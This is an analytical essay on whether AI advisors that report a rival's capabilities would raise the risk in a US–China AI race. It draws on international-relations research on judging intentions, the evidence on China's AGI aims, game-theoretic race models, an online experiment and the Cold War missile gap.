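In *Correspondence* (2015), Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen responded to the article in which Rosato first set out this thesis. All four had defended theories that the thesis would rule out. Glaser had argued that a military build-up can change a rival's beliefs about a state's motives by suggesting that it wants more than security. Kydd had argued that states which want only security can show this through costly signals, which are actions that a hostile state would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Haas and Owen emphasised domestic politics. Haas found that most American leaders believed in Mikhail Gorbachev's commitment to liberalism only after he proposed major democratic reforms, and Owen had argued that liberal states tend to trust states they regard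 as liberal.

Glaser's position matters most for the argument about advisors, because it implies that a rival's capabilities can be evidence of its intentions. If he is right, an advisor who reports that China is building far more computing power than its businesses need is also giving the president some evidence of what China wants.

Rosato replied to his critics in the same exchange and has kept his position since. To counter the idea that shared ideology creates trust, he cites the First World War, in which Germany fought four other liberal great powers. That example works only if Imperial Germany was liberal, which many historians would dispute. In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the 2021 book, he also rejects the more promising idea that many weak clues can add up to a dependable judgement.

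Much of this dispute is about how confident a leader can be of a rival's intentions, and a leader may not need to be very confident. In the stag hunt described earlier, government A does better by holding back once it puts the chance that B will hold back above two thirds. Suppose A starts at 50%, then learns something that is three times as likely if B means to hold back as it is if B means to race. A's estimate rises to 75%, so holding back becomes its best choice even though it is still far from certain.

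The confidence A needs depends on what it stands to lose. If A's payoff from holding back while B races were minus 20 instead of zero, A would have to be about 96% sure of B's restraint. Starting again from 50%, it would need three independent clues as strong as the one above. Probability theory supports Rosato's critics if the clues are independent. But a government that wants to deceive can arrange a friendly summit and a reassuring speech in the same week, and the speech then adds very little evidence to the summit.

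So the argument about advisors depends on only part of Rosato's thesis. Better odds of judging a rival's intentions correctly could calm leaders who think they could recover from losing the race. Leaders who expect the winner to dominate the world permanently would want near certainty, so Rosato's pessimism is much more relevant to them.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Rosato asks whether anyone *can* know a rival's intentions. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments have formed their judgements in practice. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She compared three explanations:

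- The *behaviour thesis* predicts that observers look at costly actions other than changes in armaments, such as sending troops abroad or signing a binding treaty.
- The *capabilities thesis* predicts that observers look at the size and growth of the rival's armed forces.
- Yarhi-Milo's own *selective attention thesis* predicts that leaders and intelligence agencies look at different things. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and what they have experienced vividly, especially in face-to-face meetings. Intelligence agencies rely on what they have most practice in measuring, which is usually weapons.

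In three cases, Yarhi-Milo checked whether judgements changed when each thesis predicted they would, and whether officials gave the reasons it predicted. The first case was Jimmy Carter's administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980.

American officials agreed that Soviet military power was growing in the late 1970s, and expected the Soviets to be able to destroy about four fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos by 1980 or 1981. Yet Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers rarely mentioned this when they discussed Soviet intentions. In February 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, and included nothing about military capabilities. Brzezinski soon concluded from Soviet involvement in Africa that Moscow had a grand design for expansion. The secretary of state, Cyrus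 Vance, saw the same involvement as opportunism, and even regarded the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as an aberration. The invasion did change Carter's mind, partly because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and believed they had established an honest relationship.

The intelligence agencies treated Soviet strategic power as the most important sign of Soviet intentions, and those that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected a more aggressive foreign policy. George Tenet, a later director of central intelligence, admitted that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them."

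The second case covers Ronald Reagan's second term, from 1985 to 1988. Reagan considered the Soviet Union expansionist until 1987. By the spring of 1988 he had changed his mind, citing Gorbachev's concessions and his own impressions from their four summits. He wrote that his chemistry with Gorbachev had produced something close to a friendship. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions and did not change his view at all. The intelligence agencies continued to describe Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical until mid-1989. They had overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, and Yarhi-Milo considers this an important reason they also overstated Soviet hostility.

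In the third case, Britain's leaders were trying to understand Nazi Germany. By mid-1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded from Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and the militarisation of German society that Hitler was determined to change the map of eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon". He gave up that belief only when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Britain's military chiefs judged the risk of war from the pace of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

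The selective attention thesis fitted the three cases best. The capabilities thesis described the intelligence agencies well but the political leaders poorly. The behaviour thesis had moderate support, since some leaders responded to costly actions but often disagreed about which actions mattered. The British case is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence and the military chiefs may have counted weapons only because that was their job.

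Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions when they projected future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections. An AI system could make the same mistake with chips if it estimated a large hidden Chinese stockpile because it assumed China was determined to win, then cited the stockpile as evidence of that determination.

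The study did not test who was right, because, as Yarhi-Milo explains, that would require establishing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders themselves believed they intended. It can't prove that intentions are unknowable, but it does show that capable people with similar information can disagree about them for years. Personal impressions were unreliable, since Hitler betrayed Chamberlain's trust within six months, while Reagan's trust in Gorbachev has held up much better. All three cases also concern democracies judging dictatorships, so they reveal little about how Beijing judges Washington.

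These findings are partly reassuring for the argument about AI advisors. None of the political leaders treated weapons counts as the main evidence of a rival's intentions, although rearmament did force them to ask what those intentions were. A president who learns how much computing power China has may therefore not conclude that China is hostile. But leaders also gave intelligence estimates little weight when judging intentions. Carter's intelligence chief, Stansfield Turner, said he had to allow that the president, who had met Brezhnev, might understand the Soviet leader better. A president who has met Xi Jinping could likewise trust his own impression over an AI advisor's good evidence about Xi's plans.

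### Does China want artificial general intelligence?

Much of the debate about intentions in the AI race concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or surpass people at essentially all intellectual work. American companies such as OpenAI openly aim to build it, but it is much less clear whether China's government has the same goal.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the evidence from early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points out that China's Politburo called for developing AGI in the spring of 2023, and that several heads of Chinese AI companies have named it as their goal. Liang of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." The sceptic replies that the Politburo's phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". A few months after the Politburo used the phrase, an article in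 the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, explained it as AI that can do several tasks, unlike specialised systems. The industry ministry then listed the same goal alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it described called for data centres with only 1,024 chips.

The believer and the sceptic also disagree about what China's AI funding shows. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The believer takes this as a sign of commitment. The sceptic notes that the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that the American Stargate project intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing power. ChinaTalk judges the sceptic's case to be stronger, especially on government policy, and finds no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon.

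Much of this evidence is about capabilities, as it was for the intelligence agencies that Yarhi-Milo studied. The sceptic argues that China didn't believe in AGI, because it had enough chips in total to build clusters of 100,000 but had spread them across many small sites. The believer blames American export controls for the lack of large clusters. An outsider can't easily distinguish a government that doesn't want something from one that can't get it. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger now holds more than 100,000 chips, but these probably serve many customers, so both the believer and the sceptic could cite it as evidence.

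Later assessments mostly support the sceptic's view. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading. It says most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) finds that Chinese technology leaders and researchers discuss AGI openly, but policymakers do not seem focused on a race to it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) contrasts this lack of focus with an American obsession with AGI.

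In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reach a different view by looking at research. They find that China's leading state-funded AI institutes are exploring other routes to AGI, including systems that learn by interacting with real surroundings, and that Wuhan is serving as a test bed. An earlier CSET study, condensed in *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"*, drew on Chinese scientific papers to argue that broadly capable AI is a matter of state policy. If this is right, analysts who look for giant clusters of chips, the American route to AGI, could miss a Chinese one. But scientists everywhere describe their work in ambitious terms to win funding, and a government can pay for research into AGI without organising its economy around it.

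These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Company founders can hope to build AGI while ministers care more about factories and hospitals, and a state institute can pursue it on a budget that is small by national standards. ChinaTalk concludes that the question is flawed because it treats China as a single actor. Irfan makes a similar objection to Rosato. An advisor should therefore say whose intentions it is describing and how much power those people have over chips and budgets.

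China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 did not settle whether China is committed to building AGI. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the plan as a central orienting document for Chinese policy. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, took its wording as a commitment to AGI. A reader objected that Chinese AI plans had used the same phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, since 2017, and that "general-purpose AI" was a better translation. The reply was that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans set top priorities which usually affect officials' promotion. This is a good reason to think officials will take the phrase seriously, but it doesn't establish what the phrase means.

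Other researchers have tried to read China's wider aims from its leaders' words. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, paying particular attention to phrases such as "struggle" and "rise of the East, decline of the West". They concluded that China's aims are limited and have long been stable, and that its leaders care most about borders, sovereignty, foreign trade and the survival of the regime. A Pekingnology piece with the same title defends this approach for relying on what the state repeatedly tells its own people rather than on a few alarming quotations.

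*Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) contains four critical letters about the study. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting words misses important evidence, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms instead of naming it. Another objection is that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown. A president would then need to know what Beijing would do with more power, and its speeches from weaker years may not reveal that. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the original findings favourably in *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025). The favourable coverage doesn't make the findings wrong, but a government with hostile plans would have welcomed them just as warmly.

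Even a firm answer about AGI would not show whether China would hold back if the United States did, which matters most in a stag hunt. In early 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's sceptic takes this as evidence of caution, while the believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. The statement fits both readings, and Ding gave up nothing by making it.

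### The view from Beijing

Chinese analysts have similar trouble judging American intentions. ChinaTalk quotes Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, warning of an "AI arms race", and The Wire China says competition with China is central to the administration's rhetoric. Commissions and think tanks have urged the government to start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Analysts in Beijing may find it hard to tell whether such proposals reflect government policy, the commercial interests of AI companies or the views of a few people in Washington. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, but the president does not necessarily share their plans.

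Official terminology can make a leader's intentions harder to establish. On 29 September 2026 an executive order told American federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new name therefore covers ordinary software such as spam filters, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A foreign reader who didn't know about the order could see a routine agency budget for "Super Intelligence" and think the agency planned to build such a system.

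The mistake would resemble the American dispute over *tongyong rengong zhineng*, with the roles reversed. Kang and colleagues' method could easily produce it. An analyst in Beijing who counted phrases in American government documents could find "Super Intelligence" spreading rapidly after September 2026, but the increase might reflect only compliance with a naming rule.

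## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make racers take more risk?

The premise that information about capabilities makes leaders less careful rests mainly on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the short mathematical paper behind Bostrom's footnote. In it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as AI teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Both later models and the paper's own arithmetic limit when that conclusion holds.

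### The original model

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore lower a team's chance of winning, which is a simple form of the safety-performance trade-off.

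The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. In an example from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, a team with an enmity of 0.4 considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad.

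The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that is too little to close most gaps between two teams. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can overtake any rival that keeps all of its own.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium in three cases. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, not even their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows everyone's.

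### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Take two teams with public information, and call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the laggard can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. The laggard stays behind as long as

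*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead, Δ, is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6. The laggard's expected payoff from losing is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

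The laggard never wins in this equilibrium. It makes the race dangerous anyway, because the leader has to be reckless enough to discourage it.

### Two races worked through

Consider first a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

With no information, both teams choose the same safety and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*es*/μ. It also loses ε/2, because in the half of races it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(2*e*), which here equals 1, so both teams are completely safe.

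With private information, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*) in equilibrium, or *c*/2 in this race. Stronger teams are more careful, and the stronger team always wins. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1. In a quarter of races the lead is larger than 1 and there is no risk. In the other three quarters the risk averages 5/9, so the average across all races is 5/12.

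If enmity and μ are both lowered to 0.5, each team chooses a safety of 1/2 when it has no information. With private information, the winner's capability averages 1/3 and its safety is two thirds of its capability, so its safety averages 2/9. With public information, the average lead is 1/6 and the leader's safety is twice its lead, so its safety averages 1/3.

| Risk of disaster | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
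|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Private information | 1/3 (33%) | 7/9 (78%) |
| Public information | 5/12 (42%) | 2/3 (67%) |

Both races are safest when the racers know no one's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information". But an advisor can't restore that ignorance. An American president already has a fair idea of American capabilities, so the advisor adds only knowledge of the rival's. That moves the president from private information, where each racer knows only its own capabilities, toward public information, where each knows both. Compared with private information, public information makes the first race more dangerous and the second one safer.

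Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the no-information case was close to reality, because teams knew what resources they had but nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The no-information case describes governments less well now that analysts can say how many months separate the best American and Chinese models.

With private information, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. With public information, teams of any strength take large risks when they are close in capability. As capability becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. At a μ of 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. So the model supports the argument about advisors best when cutting corners gains a team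 little, and the risk in those races is already low. When μ is no larger than *e*, the two-team formulas make public information safer at every enmity below 1.

More competitors also reduce the difference. With five teams instead of two in the first race, the risk is 60% with no information, 66.7% with private information and 67.2% with public information. Having five teams makes the race so dangerous already that knowing rivals' capabilities adds only half a percentage point of risk.

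### If only one side has the advisor

In this model, public information means that every team knows everything and knows that the others do too. The situation is different if an advisor briefs one president in secret. The original paper does not cover that case, but it is easy to work out.

Suppose team A learns both capabilities, while team B knows only its own and doesn't suspect that A knows more. B behaves as it would if both teams knew only their own capabilities. In the first race, B's score is half its capability, and A, knowing this, can beat it by the smallest possible margin. A now wins three quarters of the time instead of half, but the overall risk of disaster is still exactly 1/3. In the second race, A's extra knowledge lowers the risk from 78% to 76%.

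A sometimes takes more risk when it learns that it could narrowly beat a stronger B, and sometimes takes less when it learns that B is weak. These effects cancel out, or nearly do, in these two races, so a secret advisor helps its client win at the rival's expense without making disaster more likely.

This changes once B suspects that A has such an advisor. In ordinary decisions a person can ignore information that doesn't help, but in a game the other players respond to what they think that person knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that in some games where the players' interests only partly conflict, the mere possibility of AI advice can harm the player the AI is trying to help. Washington and Beijing can both buy satellite images and run AI systems, so each should expect the other to be well informed. Public information is therefore probably the better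 description of their race.

### When luck matters

The team with the higher score always wins in the original model, however small the difference. Real research is less predictable, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to allow for luck. If two states' performance levels (capability minus safety) are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

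exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

Economists call this a contest success function. The number *m* measures decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever either does. As *m* grows, the state with the higher performance becomes more likely to win, and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of function, with a measure of technological uncertainty in place of decisiveness.

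The effect of luck is easiest to see when two states know they are exactly level, which is the most dangerous situation in the original model. If one state cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, and the cut adds ε/2 in risk, as before. The expected gain equals the added risk at *s* = 2/(*em*), or the balance is at *s* = 1 if 2/(*em*) is greater than 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

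| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety chosen by two states that know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

If a race depends enough on luck, even bitter rivals who know they are evenly matched take full precautions, because skipping them is sure to add risk but only slightly improves the odds of winning.

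Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When decisiveness falls, close rivals who know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because they were cutting safety for a tiny edge that no longer decides the race. A state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities adjusts more slowly.

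Even at high decisiveness, public information does not always add much risk in this example. In the limit where the higher performer always wins, the original formulas apply and give a risk of about 49.5% for these values, whether information is private or public. The no-information case is still never more dangerous than the private-information case.

In their plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs. That warning applies to the figure of 6, which comes from one pair of values and has no obvious real-world counterpart, and nobody has measured *m* for AI.

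They suggest that early research into a new technology tends to have low decisiveness, because nobody knows which approach will work, and that decisiveness rises when researchers understand the remaining steps and the finish seems near. If that is right, capability figures could be helpful for years and then become dangerous towards the end. A leader who expects machines smarter than people within three years may already think the end is near.

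A leader's choices depend on how decisive he *thinks* the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might also cut corners because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive, even if it doesn't see the race that way itself. An advisor that presented its forecasts too confidently could therefore do harm, even if its figures for the rival's chips were correct, by making a leader believe that a small sacrifice of safety was sure to bring victory.

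Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. This seems important for AI, because a company can run a dangerous model internally long before anyone has won. When the loser's precautions also matter, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions and the risk rises in all three information cases.

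### When a lead is the greater danger

In Armstrong's model, races are more dangerous when they are close. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a clear lead can be more dangerous than a close race. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, and the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version. The powerful version gives it better odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

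If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard doesn't gamble, and the risk is lower than it would be if the laggard caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the leader may take more risks in response. This race would be safer if the laggard caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up, so those slightly behind are the most tempted to take a short cut.

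Both sides always know each other's capabilities in this model, so it doesn't compare knowing them with not knowing them. But it does affect which reports about the gap a leader should worry about. In Armstrong's model, a report that China is only slightly behind is always bad for safety, and a report that it is far behind is always good. In this model, telling Beijing that it is seven months behind could be more dangerous than telling it that it has caught up, if enmity is high and Beijing thinks it still has a chance.

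Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire, because making a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer can tempt a state to deploy it instead of a weaker one. This effect disappears once the technology is safe enough.

### Watching a rival in order to slow down

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the other's choice. Real companies and governments can speed up or slow down as they watch each other, so they can also use knowledge of a rival's capabilities to check whether it is keeping its pace, a use the models leave out.

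Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two AI firms. They built the model after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier", and they think it may also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* below 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

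The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of their examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, the firms race. If it is above 1, racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between these values, mutual racing and mutual pacing can each be stable, much as in a stag hunt.

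These results assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden until its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that had promised to keep pace could now race in secret. If the lag is a year and safety research moves at half speed, the firm gains half a year of progress before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't take back the lead.

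For intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR monitor it. The leading laboratories' unreleased models are the kind of hidden capability that makes pacing harder. Transparency can't produce restraint when the risk of disaster is low, and firms will hold back without it when the risk is high enough.

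An earlier model by the same economists has a similar result. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm permanently stop developing, and varied how long its rival takes to notice. If both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at a definite point. If they notice too slowly, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. In one example, where firms discount future profits at 10% per period, this can happen when a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

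This seriously weakens the premise that capability information makes racers reckless. A president who uses a chip count to see how narrow the American lead is could use the same count to check whether China has kept to an agreed limit. If there is no prospect of such an agreement, the earlier models are the better guide.

Some of the pressure to race has little to do with what competitors know about each other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed, and above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the forces behind racing into impatience, the harm a firm does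 to others but ignores, and the contest with its rivals. News about a rival's capabilities mostly affects the contest, so even perfect information would leave the other two forces largely unchanged.

### An experiment with 172 pairs

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and matched them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds.

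The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and companies that tied shared it. But a winner could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that finished behind always kept its earnings from the rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance. They expected participants to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis, and participants often played Unsafe even at 90%.

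The rules may help to explain this, because a lead of even half a step won the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A participant who also always plays Safe earns 9 from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. One who plays Unsafe just once wins the whole prize unless they lose everything, and the chance of that is only 10% even in the 90% group. Their expected payoff is about 99. A high maximum risk therefore does little to deter a participant from taking a small risk for a narrow lead.

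The results behind the paper's title come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after the registered tests had failed. These analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. Participants who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

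The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effects are small and in the opposite direction. These data are therefore too weak to show that falling behind drives unsafe development.

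The experiment varied risk but not information. Every participant could see the opponent's progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last move, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful without that knowledge. Testing this would require a group that couldn't see the opponent's progress. Even then, the race would be about as decisive as a race can be, and that is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect public information to do the most harm. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides.

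The experiment suggests that people who can see a rival respond more consistently to its conduct than to its position in the race. Position indicates capability, while an unsafe move is a clue to how the rival intends to behave. If leaders react in the same way, a report that Chinese developers had skipped safety tests might weaken American precautions more than a higher estimate of China's chip supply would.

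AI systems are not an easy substitute for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices responded quite differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Some could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the score, and describing the same game differently could change a model's choices. A leader who asked an AI advisor to simulate a race with China might therefore learn more about that model than about China.

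### Known enmity

Armstrong's model and the ones that build on it treat enmity as a number that both sides know. Each side also knows how the other reasons, so it can work out how careful its rival will be. Once capabilities are public, neither side has any uncertainty about the other's plans. Real leaders don't have this knowledge. *Racing to Ruin* partly allows for that, because in one version of its model, a firm can doubt whether its rival would ever stop.

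The omission matters because enmity can affect the risk more than information does. In the first worked race, going from private to public information raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Halving enmity lowers it to 19% with private information and 23% with public.

A leader could also be wrong about a rival's enmity. In the rule that sets the leader's safety at Δ/*e*, *e* is the laggard's enmity, because that determines how much the laggard would risk to win. Suppose the leader knows its lead is 0.3 and believes the laggard's enmity is 1, when it is really 0.5. The leader will accept a 70% chance of disaster when 40% would have been enough to hold off the laggard. The extra risk comes entirely from misjudging the laggard's enmity, since the leader has perfect information about capabilities.

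## Has learning a rival's true strength ever calmed a race?

In the formal models, news about a rival's strength can raise or lower the danger. There are few clean historical tests, but one came between 1957 and 1961, when the United States feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles and then found that the Soviets were far behind.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to America. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears.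 In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the "mass production" of ICBMs. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* shows that CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

The figure of 500 had come from an earlier scare about bombers. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air show in July 1955. The Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed and came to expect 500 within a few years, partly because it calculated that the Soviets would need that many to hit their targets in America. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. They concluded, correctly, that the factory was making bombers in batches of five rather than ten, and the agencies dropped the bomber forecast.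 But by Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 and applied it to ICBMs instead.

The missile forecasts fell gradually at first, then sharply. The table shows how many ICBM launchers the agencies expected the Soviets to have in about mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum to the CIA official Robert Amory.

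| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the majority's range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Agreed with the majority |

The true number was four.

Each service's forecast suited its budget interests. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one under Air Force control, while the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, believed that the Air Force had offered its figures in good faith. Budget interests and good faith could both have played a part, because the evidence was thin enough for honest analysts to see what they expected. The Army and Navy forecasts were the most accurate, but few people took them seriously,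 partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

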